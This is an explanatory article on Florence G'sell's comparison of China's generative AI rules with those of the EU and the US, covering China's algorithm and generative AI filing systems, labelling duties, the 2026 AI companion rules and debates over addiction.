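# Florence G'sell's comparison of China's generative AI rules with those of the EU and the US

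## G'sell's report and its three models of regulation

Florence G'sell is a French professor of private law who compares how governments regulate new technologies. *Regulating under Uncertainty* (2024) is her survey of the world's rules on generative AI, the software behind chatbots and image generators. This software learns patterns from very large collections of data and uses them to produce new text, pictures, sound or video. Most of the survey's legal analysis covers the EU, China and the United States, which G'sell uses to illustrate three ways of governing a technology. China had binding rules for generative AI in force by August 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act and the US government was relying on promises it had asked companies to make.

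G'sell first specialized in tort law (the law of compensation for harm), judicial systems and comparative law, according to *Florence G'sell*, a staff profile from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. She later turned to online platforms, blockchain and digital sovereignty, mostly in the EU and the US. She is on leave from the University of Lorraine and directs Stanford's Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies. She also held a chair in digital governance and sovereignty at Sciences Po in Paris from 2019 to 2025, according to a newer Stanford University profile, also titled *Florence G'sell*.

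G'sell made research visits to Asia in late 2025. *Regulating AI in a fragmented world* (2026), an interview published by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, lists universities in Singapore, Seoul and Taiwan among her contacts there. At National Taiwan University on 3 November 2025, she discussed European, American and Asian regulatory cultures with two law professors, according to CIEL (2025), the law centre that hosted her. Neither account mentions a visit to mainland China.

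### How the report came about

The project began with a Stanford policy course in spring 2023. A draft dated July 2024 covers the rules as they stood that June. The official summary page, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), presents a revised second edition, which G'sell's team updated to September 2024. The finished text is 460 pages long, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report Unpacks Governance Strategies and Risk Analysis for Generative AI*. G'sell was not drafting a model law, and her stated aim was to put every option then "on the table" in one place so that governments could learn from one another.

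The report has seven chapters. The first four cover the ways a state can regulate, how companies build and supply generative models, the risks of those models, and what the industry does voluntarily about those risks. Chapter 5, which takes up roughly half of the July draft, covers national and regional rules, with about a hundred pages on the EU, just under seventy on the US and just under forty on China. G'sell gives the EU the most space because, in her view, the AI Act raises many of the basic choices that any lawmaker has to face. Chapter 6 covers international bodies such as the UN and the G7, and chapter 7 concludes.

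G'sell is the only named author, but she did not research the China pages alone. In the acknowledgements, she thanks Professor Jiaying Jiang, Jasmine Shao and Sabina Nong for "a comprehensive and precise overview of the Chinese framework". Other members of the team did similar work on the US, India, Brazil and Japan. She names nobody in particular for the EU, her own field, which suggests she may have written that part herself.

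The description of China's rules can fairly be attributed to G'sell, who published it under her name and is responsible for it. It is weaker evidence of what she herself found in the Chinese texts, because it is unclear from the acknowledgements who drafted which passage. The comparative scheme is more clearly hers, since it covers every jurisdiction in the book and no contributor is credited with it. Her remarks in the 2026 interview are her own.

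### The regulator's dilemma

The "uncertainty" in the title is about when to regulate. A legislature may stifle a useful technology if it acts early against every imaginable risk, but if it waits, the harm may already have happened and the industry may have settled into habits that are hard to change.

G'sell sees risks both in strict or early regulation and in waiting. Large companies can absorb the cost of strict requirements on training data or testing more easily than small ones, so a badly designed rule may protect the firms that already dominate the market. Early rules can also become outdated. The EU adopted its data protection law, the GDPR, in 2016, and G'sell considers it ill-suited to generative AI, which leaves companies and users unsure how it applies. On the risk of waiting, she points out that people were using image generators to create child sexual abuse material before developers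 had effective safeguards in place.

The choice is harder still because most of the people who understand the technology work for the companies that a regulator would have to restrain. G'sell cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 51 notable machine-learning models from industry in 2023 and 15 from universities. A government can ask the companies for help, but they have an interest in what it decides. This creates a risk of what lawyers call regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules, or the officials who apply them, to its own advantage.

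G'sell argues that governments cannot wait for complete information before regulating, because by then it may be too late to change the technology's course. She concedes that regulation can backfire "if not done well". She was more tentative at a Stanford panel on 28 October 2024, where, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, she spoke of "a complicated dilemma where one should have various options".

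G'sell's case for acting early depends on how easily a government can undo each kind of mistake. She is right that legislators should not wait if they can repair a bad rule in a year or two but the harm from an unregulated technology is permanent. Her case is much weaker if bad rules tend to be hard to change. Provisional rules are one way to make early action less risky, and China's rules for generative AI have "interim" in their title.

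### From laissez-faire to command-and-control

G'sell places the possible responses on a spectrum according to how much the state leaves to companies. Laissez-faire is at one end, where the government sets no special rules and trusts the market to reward safe products. Command-and-control regulation is at the other, where the state sets binding requirements and enforces them itself. She puts the United States near the laissez-faire end, China at the opposite extreme and the EU in between.

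Under **encouraged self-regulation**, companies set their own rules at the government's urging. In July and September 2023, leading American AI companies pledged, at the White House's request, to follow several good practices, including watermarking (embedding a detectable signal in AI-generated content). G'sell counts this as self-regulation, despite the government's role, because the pledges are not legally binding. The approach has the advantage that the rules come from people who know the technology and can revise them quickly, and the industry bears the cost. Its weakness is enforcement, because without an independent body to check compliance, the public has to trust companies that are under pressure from competitors.

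G'sell uses the phrase specifically for those White House pledges in the chapter that introduces it, while the Stanford news piece applies it to the American model as a whole. Both uses refer to policy from the Biden years. President Biden's main measure on AI, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, directed federal agencies to write guidance and use their existing powers. President Trump has since rescinded it, as G'sell notes in the Renaissance Numérique interview.

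**Co-regulation**, in its stricter sense, means that the state sets binding goals and works out the details with companies. The AI Act, for example, takes this approach to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. The Act places legal duties on the companies that provide these models. Industry, national authorities, academics and civil society groups then draw up codes of practice that spell out how to meet those duties. A provider can follow a code to show that it complies with the Act, and EU authorities monitor whether it does.

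G'sell uses the term "co-regulation" more loosely. She discusses under the same heading the working group of more than 2,500 members through which NIST, the American standards agency, developed guidance on generative AI, although companies don't have to follow that guidance. By her account, therefore, the US had some co-regulation too. She also doubts that co-regulation avoids the problems of self-regulation, because industry can still shape the standards to suit itself and most such schemes don't produce binding rules.

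**Command-and-control regulation** is the traditional kind. In China, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file information about its algorithm with the authorities, who can order it to suspend the service if it seriously breaks the rules. G'sell sees binding regulation generally as having the advantage that a public authority can force companies to hand over information they would prefer to keep. Its drawbacks create the regulator's dilemma.

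The EU's place in the middle of the line is an average over very different rules. The AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and puts detailed obligations on AI in areas like medicine, hiring and border control, but it leaves spam filters and video games alone. G'sell says that parts of the Act are command-and-control and other parts co-regulation. A European company selling an AI tool for hospitals may therefore face a stricter regime than the word "middle" suggests.

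Placing China at the far end is also a simplification. The July draft itself records that Chinese regulators dropped or relaxed several requirements for generative AI after companies and others commented on an earlier version. That is compatible with command-and-control, since the state still decides and the rules still bind, but the label describes the finished rules better than the way officials arrive at them. A country's place on the line also doesn't show what its government wants the rules to achieve. Democracies can use command-and-control too, as the EU does in parts of the AI Act, so G'sell's description of China as "one paradigm for authoritarian regimes" is a claim about political purpose that needs its own evidence.

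### Targeted or horizontal, administrative or statutory

Two other differences between the three systems have little to do with how strict they are.

One difference is scope. China has issued targeted rules, each covering a single technology or service: recommendation algorithms (which choose what users see in a feed or a shop), deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, including deepfakes) and generative AI services. The EU put its main rules into one horizontal law, which covers AI in general and sorts AI systems by risk.

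Regulators can write a targeted rule for a new product without reopening everything else. But targeted rules can overlap, so a company offering an AI video generator in China may have to satisfy both the deep synthesis rules and the generative AI rules. A horizontal law avoids much of that overlap, but its drafters have to anticipate new developments. The EU's drafters did so only in part. The AI Act began as a law about particular uses of AI, and negotiators added the provisions on general-purpose models along the way.

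The other difference is who makes the rule. Legislatures pass statutes, while government departments issue administrative rules, which rank below statutes but can bind companies just as firmly. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are administrative rules, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other departments. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023. The final text followed on 10 July and took effect on 15 August. Few legislatures work that fast. The AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and went through several versions before they adopted it in June 2024.

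The lower rank affects how violations are punished. Under the Interim Measures, officials first look for penalties in existing legislation, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which the standing committee of China's legislature passed in 2021. Where that legislation provides no penalty, the departments can warn a company, criticise it publicly, order it to correct the problem or, in serious cases, suspend its service. G'sell's draft calls the Interim Measures a "new law", which is harmless in everyday English but can mislead a reader comparing them with the AI Act into assuming that the two have the same legal standing.

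The scope of an AI rule does not depend on its legal rank. China's AI rules are targeted administrative measures, while the EU's AI Act is a statute that applies across sectors. American states have passed targeted statutes, for instance on deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. Biden's order was broad, but it came from the president rather than Congress.

China considered changing its approach in both respects. In June 2023 the State Council, the country's central government, listed a general AI law among the bills it planned to submit to the legislature's standing committee. That August, experts from government-led think tanks, including the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a model text for such a law. G'sell found no further official progress by mid-2024.

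## How China's rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI work

China's three sets of AI rules, which took effect between March 2022 and August 2023, overlap by design. The Interim Measures on generative AI use the filing procedure from the recommendation rules and the labelling duty from the deep synthesis rules, so a chatbot company has to read all three to know its obligations.

### Recommendation algorithms and the registry

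The CAC issued the recommendation algorithm provisions jointly with the market regulator and the industry and public security ministries. They took effect on 1 March 2022. The draft had put the CAC alone in charge, according to the notes to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a Stanford project's English translation. Article 2 covers anyone in mainland China who uses algorithms to provide information to users online. The algorithms it lists include personalised feeds, search filters, software that assigns jobs to workers and, already, algorithms that generate content.

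Some of the duties protect users and workers. Providers must tell users that an algorithm is at work and publish its basic principles (Article 16), and let them switch recommendations off (Article 17). They must not use shopping habits to charge users unreasonably different prices (Article 21). Article 20 protects the pay and rest of people whose work an algorithm schedules, whom Carnegie Endowment (2024) identifies as gig workers. Other duties concern public opinion. Article 11 requires providers to show content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of trending searches, while Article 14 forbids them to manipulate those lists otherwise.

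If a company breaks the rules on user notice or filing and no statute already sets a penalty, officials can warn it and order a correction. If the company refuses or the case is serious, Article 31 requires officials to suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). Article 32 leaves breaches of the duties on content, pricing and security assessment to other legislation.

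Such a fine is small for a large platform. The algorithm registry is the more lasting part of the provisions. Article 24 requires a filing from providers whose services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The provisions don't define these phrases, but they roughly mean that a service could shape what people think or move them to act together. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to check that the filing is complete. If it is, the office must accept it, issue a number and publish the entry (Article 25). The company must then display the number with a link to the public information (Article 26). Because the self-assessment is separate from the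 text for publication, the public entry need not contain the company's own account of its risks.

On paper, a company registers after launching its service. Article 27 separately requires a security assessment, but the official handling the filing only has to check that it is complete. Officials can revoke the filing of a company that submits false information and, in serious cases, impose the same fine (Article 33).

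### Labels and identity checks for deep synthesis

The CAC and the ministries for industry and public security issued the deep synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 23 defines deep synthesis to include question-and-answer dialogue, according to the translation in the AGORA database of AI laws (*Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022), so chatbots came under binding Chinese rules months before the Interim Measures existed. The provisions also bind "technical supporters", the companies that supply the tools behind someone else's service.

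Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a mobile number or identity card, and bars them from letting unverified users publish anything. Article 10 requires providers to review users' inputs and the system's outputs, using software or staff, and to keep a database of features for recognising illegal or "negative" content. In the interview with Renaissance Numérique, G'sell mentions prompt monitoring as a mark of a surveillance state. Article 10 is one legal basis for that monitoring, which the companies must carry out themselves and then report what they find.

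The rules require two kinds of label. Article 16 requires a technical mark that does not interfere with use on everything the service generates or edits. Article 17 adds a conspicuous label where the public might be misled, as with chatbots that write like a person, cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes. Nobody may remove either kind of label (Article 18). Providers of tools that edit faces or voices must also prompt users to notify the person being edited and get their consent (Article 14), and must have the tool assessed for security (Article 15). App stores have to check a service's filing and assessment (Article 13), which gives developers a practical reason to complete them.

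The provisions set no fines of their own. Under Article 22, officials apply existing laws, with heavier penalties where the consequences are serious. Article 21 lets officials who find a larger security risk make a provider stop registering new users or suspend the service, which could cost a growing company far more than 100,000 yuan.

### What the Interim Measures require

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The exemption extends beyond research, so a bank whose staff draft memos with a language model is outside the Measures, but it probably comes under them if it opens the same model to its customers. The law firm DLA Piper warns in its guide *Artificial Intelligence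 in China* that "public" is interpreted very broadly. The Measures also cover foreign services, and under Article 20 the CAC can have other agencies block those that break the rules.

The official summary of G'sell's report says China's laws place "significant restrictions on AI development". This is imprecise, because the Measures don't apply to a laboratory until it offers something to the public. They then cover development too, because the provider is responsible for how it trained its model. Article 7 requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Providers must also take "effective measures" to make the data more accurate,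 objective and diverse. When people label the data by hand, Article 8 requires providers to give them clear instructions and training, and to spot-check their work.

Article 4 contains the content rule that outsiders cite most, which requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party adopted these twelve official values in 2012, and they range from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendliness. They are too broad for an engineer to test a chatbot against, but the clause also names kinds of content that Chinese law already bans, including calls to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Some of these would be illegal in many countries, but others, such as harming the nation's image, give officials wide discretion. Article 4 also requires measures against discrimination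 in training data and algorithm design.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, even though the user writes the prompt. Sun and Zeng point out in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that this category was meant for people and organisations that create content themselves, and fits a chatbot company awkwardly. The extent of the responsibility may stay unclear until regulators investigate a case.

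Article 17 creates the duty to carry out a security assessment and file an algorithm. It does not specify what the assessment should test, but refers to "relevant state provisions". Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, who must keep trade secrets confidential.

### From the April draft to the July text

Comments on the draft closed on 10 May 2023. The CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, only thirteen days later, according to Sun and Zeng. In that short time the text had become much easier to comply with:

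- The draft required providers to ensure that training data was true and accurate. The final text asks for effective measures to improve it, which a company training on billions of web pages can at least attempt.
- The draft gave providers three months to stop a model from producing the same illegal content again. The final text requires them to correct the model but sets no deadline.
- Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan disappeared, as did the power to terminate a service. Suspension remained.
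- A ban on profiling users from what they type also disappeared.
- The exemption for organisations that do not serve the public was new, and so were three articles (3, 5 and 6) promising support for innovation.

The draft already required developers to assess their systems and submit the results to regulators, according to the summary in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The final text narrowed that duty to services with influence on public opinion. This weakens Sun and Zeng's view that the duty to carry out a security assessment and file algorithms offsets the softer penalties. Dropping the fines also matters less than it seems, because Article 21 requires officials to apply other statutes first. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a company's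 annual turnover.

Sun and Zeng say that comments from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes close to the industry ministry, appear to have influenced the changes to the text. Other government departments may have had as much influence. The CAC drafted the rules alone, but the final version was also signed by the state planning commission and the science ministry, whose job is to promote the technology. The recommendation provisions had also gained co-signatories after the draft stage.

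Officials relaxed requirements that were technically impossible or commercially burdensome, but they kept the rules on political content, which Sun and Zeng note the final Article 4 extends to users. This fits G'sell's remark in the interview that, apart from the mandatory provisions on surveillance, the Chinese model is quite flexible and involves extensive dialogue with companies.

### A second filing system for generative AI

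Article 17 of the Interim Measures directs providers to the existing algorithm registry. In practice, the CAC also created a separate procedure that is not apparent from the legal texts. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed how this procedure works from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

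By this account, the original algorithm filing is largely a formality. The generative AI filing is much harder, because officials test the model before the public can use it, sometimes over several rounds. A company that does not pass is not formally rejected, but adjusts its model and tries again until officials are satisfied, which may take some companies a long time. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so there is no reliable refusal rate. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

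The interviews are the weak point of this evidence. Some of the lawyers contradicted one another, for example on whether provincial offices run the tests themselves or only pass documents to Beijing, and all of them described procedures that kept changing. Still, lawyers who had taken companies through the process agreed on the central finding, which makes it hard to dismiss. The registry began as a record of algorithms already in use, but the state now decides whether public chatbots can launch.

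An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed can take a lighter route and register with the local cyberspace office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the latest announcement of filed services from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals exclude the older algorithm registry. At the end of 2025 they were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The totals therefore rose by 497 filings and 520 registrations in ten months, compared with 446 and 330 in all of 2025, and new registrations overtook new filings. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume and wanted to reserve the thorough procedure for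 riskier models. Growth in the lighter route would ease that problem.

### A chatbot from filing to illegal output

Suppose a startup in Beijing has trained its own language model and wants to open a chatbot to the public.

The Interim Measures do not apply while only the company's own staff use the model. The company should still record where its training data came from and how its staff labelled it, because it will need both records later. It then makes the ordinary algorithm filing, usually under the deep synthesis rules. If it also plans to sell the model to other businesses, it may need two entries. According to Bit Wise, Baidu has one entry as a service provider for its consumer chatbot, ERNIE, and another as a technical supporter for its business products.

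The startup then makes its generative AI filing through the Beijing cyberspace office. It submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts that let officials or their contractors question the chatbot. Their questions are not public, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus on banned content. Companies therefore write and submit some of the "lists of banned key words" that G'sell mentions. By February 2026, the average filing in Beijing took two months, after the city introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If the startup had built its chatbot on another company's filed model, it could have skipped this filing and registered locally.

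At launch, the company displays the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page. It verifies users' identities, has them accept a service agreement, labels the chatbot's answers as AI-generated and opens a channel for complaints.

A month later, a user gets the chatbot to write an article supporting separatism. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the company to stop the output, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the incident. If the user was deliberately breaking the law, the company must also act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account, and keep the records. If the company does nothing, officials would look to the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes for a penalty and could suspend the chatbot in a serious case.

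### Rules added since 2025

The startup's labelling duty has become more detailed since the 2022 rules. In March 2025 the CAC and three other departments issued new labelling measures, translated as *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The measures and an accompanying technical standard took effect on 1 September 2025. They apply to providers under all three older instruments and cover content from its creation to its distribution, as the law firm DS Avocats explains. A generated file must carry both a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in its metadata (the information stored with a file). Social platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it, even if the person posting the file doesn't disclose that it is synthetic.

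An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. The January issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, presents it as a foundation for governing AI. The law's new article on AI provides for state support of research and computing power, and for better ethics rules and risk monitoring, but creates no new filing or testing requirement. Companies are more likely to notice the maximum fine for failing to deal with banned content, which the amendment raised to 10 million yuan. The Interim Measures rely on this law for enforcement.

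Separate rules for AI services that imitate human companions followed in July 2026. That month the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a clean-up campaign, according to the July issue from Merits & Tree. The product count is several times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by October. It is a poor measure of evasion, because many of the products may have been small tools that never needed their own filing, but it is some evidence that much of the enforcement happens after launch and outside the filing system.

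China still has no general AI law, according to Legal 500's overview, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In July 2026 the state planning commission said it was speeding up work on an AI law, as Merits & Tree also reported, three years after the State Council first put one on its legislative plan.

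## What G'sell says sets China apart from the EU and the US

The official summary of the 2024 report, published under G'sell's name, puts China at "the extreme opposite pole" from the United States in how much it leaves to companies. In her interview with Renaissance Numérique, G'sell focuses more on the Chinese government's aims. She says China's rules centre on information control (deciding what people and machines may publish) and follow "the logic of a surveillance state", which she contrasts with the traditional concerns of AI safety. But she finds the Chinese model "quite flexible" outside those rules.

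### Strict on content, flexible elsewhere

These accounts are consistent if Beijing is strict about political content and accommodating about most other things, as it was when it revised the Interim Measures. G'sell suggests that one reason it is accommodating is that the Chinese are determined to win the AI race. From what she understood, they also give developers free or nearly free electricity for data centres. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) finds a similar balance in the Interim Measures between the strict requirements on training data and the exemption for non-public uses.

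Dialogue with companies can't be what separates the EU from China on G'sell's spectrum. The 2024 summary places the EU in the middle because its governments have a "dialogic relationship" with companies and respond to new developments step by step. But in the interview, G'sell finds "extensive dialogue" and a "highly iterative process" in China too, so by her earlier description China also has a good deal of co-regulation.

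The systems differ more clearly in what a company can do when dialogue with regulators fails. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that Western governments have to respect the autonomy of private companies, while regulators in a one-party state can intervene directly in how companies develop and release AI. In the EU, a provider can refuse to sign a code of practice, as Meta did in July 2025, and show compliance another way. It can also challenge a fine in court. A Chinese provider whose chatbot fails the officials' test has to change the model and try again.

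The "non-binding guidelines" that G'sell mentions may also be more binding than they seem. According to *Regulatory Markets*, China's standards agency has turned the Interim Measures into specific tests and benchmarks. If officials use these to decide whether a chatbot can launch, companies will treat them as law. But CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of one national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in an industry where competition is fierce and models change fast. Some of the flexibility G'sell noticed may therefore come from weak enforcement.

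### The three systems point by point

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels according to their intended use. The limited-risk level, between high-risk systems and those the Act leaves unregulated, mainly requires transparency. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are talking to a machine. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk", have extra duties. They must evaluate their models and test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

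The US has no comparable federal statute. The best state law for a comparison is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. *California’s SB1047 vs EU AI Act* (G'sell, Gillman and Ayer, 2024) compared that bill with the European law. The California entries in this table draw on Fine's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*.

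| | China | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of law | Administrative rules, each for one kind of service | One statute for AI in general, plus codes of practice | State statutes and voluntary commitments |
| What triggers a duty | Offering a service to the public, with more duties if it could influence opinion | The system's intended use; for general-purpose models, putting the model on the market | In SB 53, training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations |
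| Checks before release | Self-assessment, then testing by officials | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | In SB 53, no official approval; large developers publish their own safety framework |
| What counts as harm | Banned content, but also discrimination, privacy violations and addiction | Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights | In SB 53, over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
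| Who enforces | The CAC with other departments | National authorities; the European Commission for general-purpose models | In SB 53, the state attorney general |

For a small company that adapts an existing model into a homework helper for schools, China's rules differ more from the EU's than the EU's do from California's. In China, the company has to register or file before opening the app to the public, because a chatbot that talks to many people could influence opinion. The EU would require little beyond telling pupils that they are using AI, unless the tool also grades them, which would make it high-risk. California's SB 53 would not affect the company, since adapting a model takes far less computing power than the law's threshold.

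For developers of very large models, the EU's and California's rules are more like each other than like China's. Both address catastrophic accidents and misuse. California's SB 53 lists expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade human control. China's Interim Measures have no equivalent list, which supports G'sell's remark that the country's binding rules have little to do with traditional AI safety.

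The table also shows that "checks before release" can mislead, because the phrase covers different procedures. The EU's conformity assessment shows that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements, and the provider often carries it out itself. Of the three jurisdictions, only China requires state approval before an ordinary chatbot is released to the public.

Ranking the three by the size of their fines gives almost the opposite order. According to Fine, companies risk fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the AI Act's bans, and up to $1 million under SB 53. China's AI-specific rules set far lower fines, but suspension is the bigger threat there, so comparing fines alone would make China look lenient.

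### EU backtracking and American fragmentation

The interview came out in June 2026 but probably took place around the turn of the year. G'sell had just returned from Asia, and President Trump had just issued an executive order against state AI laws.

That order was his second attempt to stop states from regulating AI. A ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation had failed in Congress, and G'sell doubts that a president can do the same by decree, since the constitution leaves legislative powers with the states. She expected the dispute to end up in court. She also understands why technology executives complain about hundreds of different state laws. When she is in Silicon Valley, she uses that complaint to defend Europe, telling people that the EU passed one law so that companies wouldn't face 27 national ones.

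This is a good argument for a single law, but such a law only helps companies if it doesn't keep changing, and G'sell worries that it will. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, singled out the AI Act as a burden in his report on European competitiveness. G'sell says the EU is now postponing duties on high-risk AI and reopening the GDPR because it fears Trump's reaction. She thinks adopting ambitious rules and then retreating from them sends "a very contradictory signal". She no longer expects a "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt European standards, as many did with the GDPR.

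California is a partial exception. Fine says the state followed Europe with SB 53, as it had on privacy, but finds little in common between the bill and its European counterpart beyond their general purpose.

By December 2026, the "co-regulation" label fit the EU better in practice than it had on paper in 2024. Industry helps to write the details of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act's original timetable, these rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The high-risk duties, which include the conformity assessment, are the part of the Act that most resembles command-and-control, and their timetable has slipped. They were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in many cases until December 2027.

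The American label, "encouraged self-regulation", is more outdated. It described the Biden White House, but Trump has since rescinded Biden's Executive Order 14110, moving federal policy closer to laissez-faire. California has moved further from it, and large developers there now have binding duties to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A single point on the spectrum can't represent both federal and California policy.

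The contrast with China still holds for official approval before launch and for political content. The claim that China has binding AI rules and the US does not is weaker.

### Is China alone in worrying about addiction?

G'sell says the Chinese are "the only ones who are genuinely concerned about the issue of ...", a point in China's favour that doesn't fit the description of it as a surveillance state. She refers to a Chinese text about reducing the risk of addiction, especially for children. She says Americans completely reject the idea, while Europe deals with it less explicitly, through the GDPR and child protection law. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, she has worked on the subject as a member of the expert group that President Macron set up on children's access to screens.

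She doesn't name the Chinese text, but two with provisions on addiction were in force when she spoke. Article 8 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Management of Algorithm Recommendations for Internet Information Services* (2022) forbids algorithms that induce addiction or excessive consumption in users of any age. Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires "effective measures" against minors' overreliance on or addiction to generative AI, in the translation published by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Neither article specifies what a company has to do.

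The newer rules on humanlike AI are much more specific. The CAC and four other departments issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual girlfriend or a companion for an elderly person. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are outside their scope unless they offer such interaction too. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the duties article by article:

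- Companies must not design a service to replace real social contact or make users addicted, and must not flatter users so excessively that they become dependent (Articles 8 and 10).
- Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives at all. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services (Article 14).
- After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind users how long they have been on it. If someone shows signs of dependence, a pop-up must remind them that they are talking to AI (Article 18).
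- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to hold them there (Article 19).

If a user seems to be in immediate danger of suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It must also send the authorities a safety assessment before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. If a violation harms someone's life or health, the fine can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

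*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the custom companions that users had built on Doubao and Qwen. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao also suspended such features. A $30,000 fine would hardly worry companies of this size, so it is more likely that they didn't want to answer for millions of characters they hadn't designed, under a regulator that can suspend the whole service.

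Xinhua, China's state news agency, also reported a survey that helps explain officials' concern. In the 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over a fifth agreed that they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. That answer alone doesn't show that they are addicted. The withdrawals are good evidence that the rules have changed what companies offer, but they don't show whether children now depend less on chatbots.

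G'sell's claim about China has become stronger since she made it, but her claim about everyone else was already too broad. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also requires companies to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Social media laws mention addiction more explicitly. In 2024 New York passed the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act, and California passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. With laws like these in two of the largest states, it is hard to say that Americans "completely reject" the issue. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, likewise calls China the "latest jurisdiction"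 to act on harms from companion chatbots.

A narrower version of the claim holds up better. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, compares a draft of the Chinese companion rules with the New York and California laws. Xin argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let adults decide what relationship they want with it, and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese draft treats emotional dependence as a harm in its own right, because it damages the user's relationships with other people. The difference is real, and it explains why the Chinese two-hour reminder applies to adults too. The Chinese approach also gives the state a say in what counts as a healthy private life, which some American legislators would reject even if they were worried about addiction.

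G'sell leaves out the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. At a conference of the French child protection group e-Enfance (2026), a speaker involved in enforcing that law said that TikTok's design was, at this stage, incompatible with it. Possible remedies included warning messages, a black-and-white mode and fewer notifications, which would make the app harder to use compulsively. The speaker admitted that reaching this point had taken nearly three years. The AI Act also bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. G'sell is right that neither law sets out duties on chatbot dependence as explicitly as China's rules do, but European regulators are clearly concerned.

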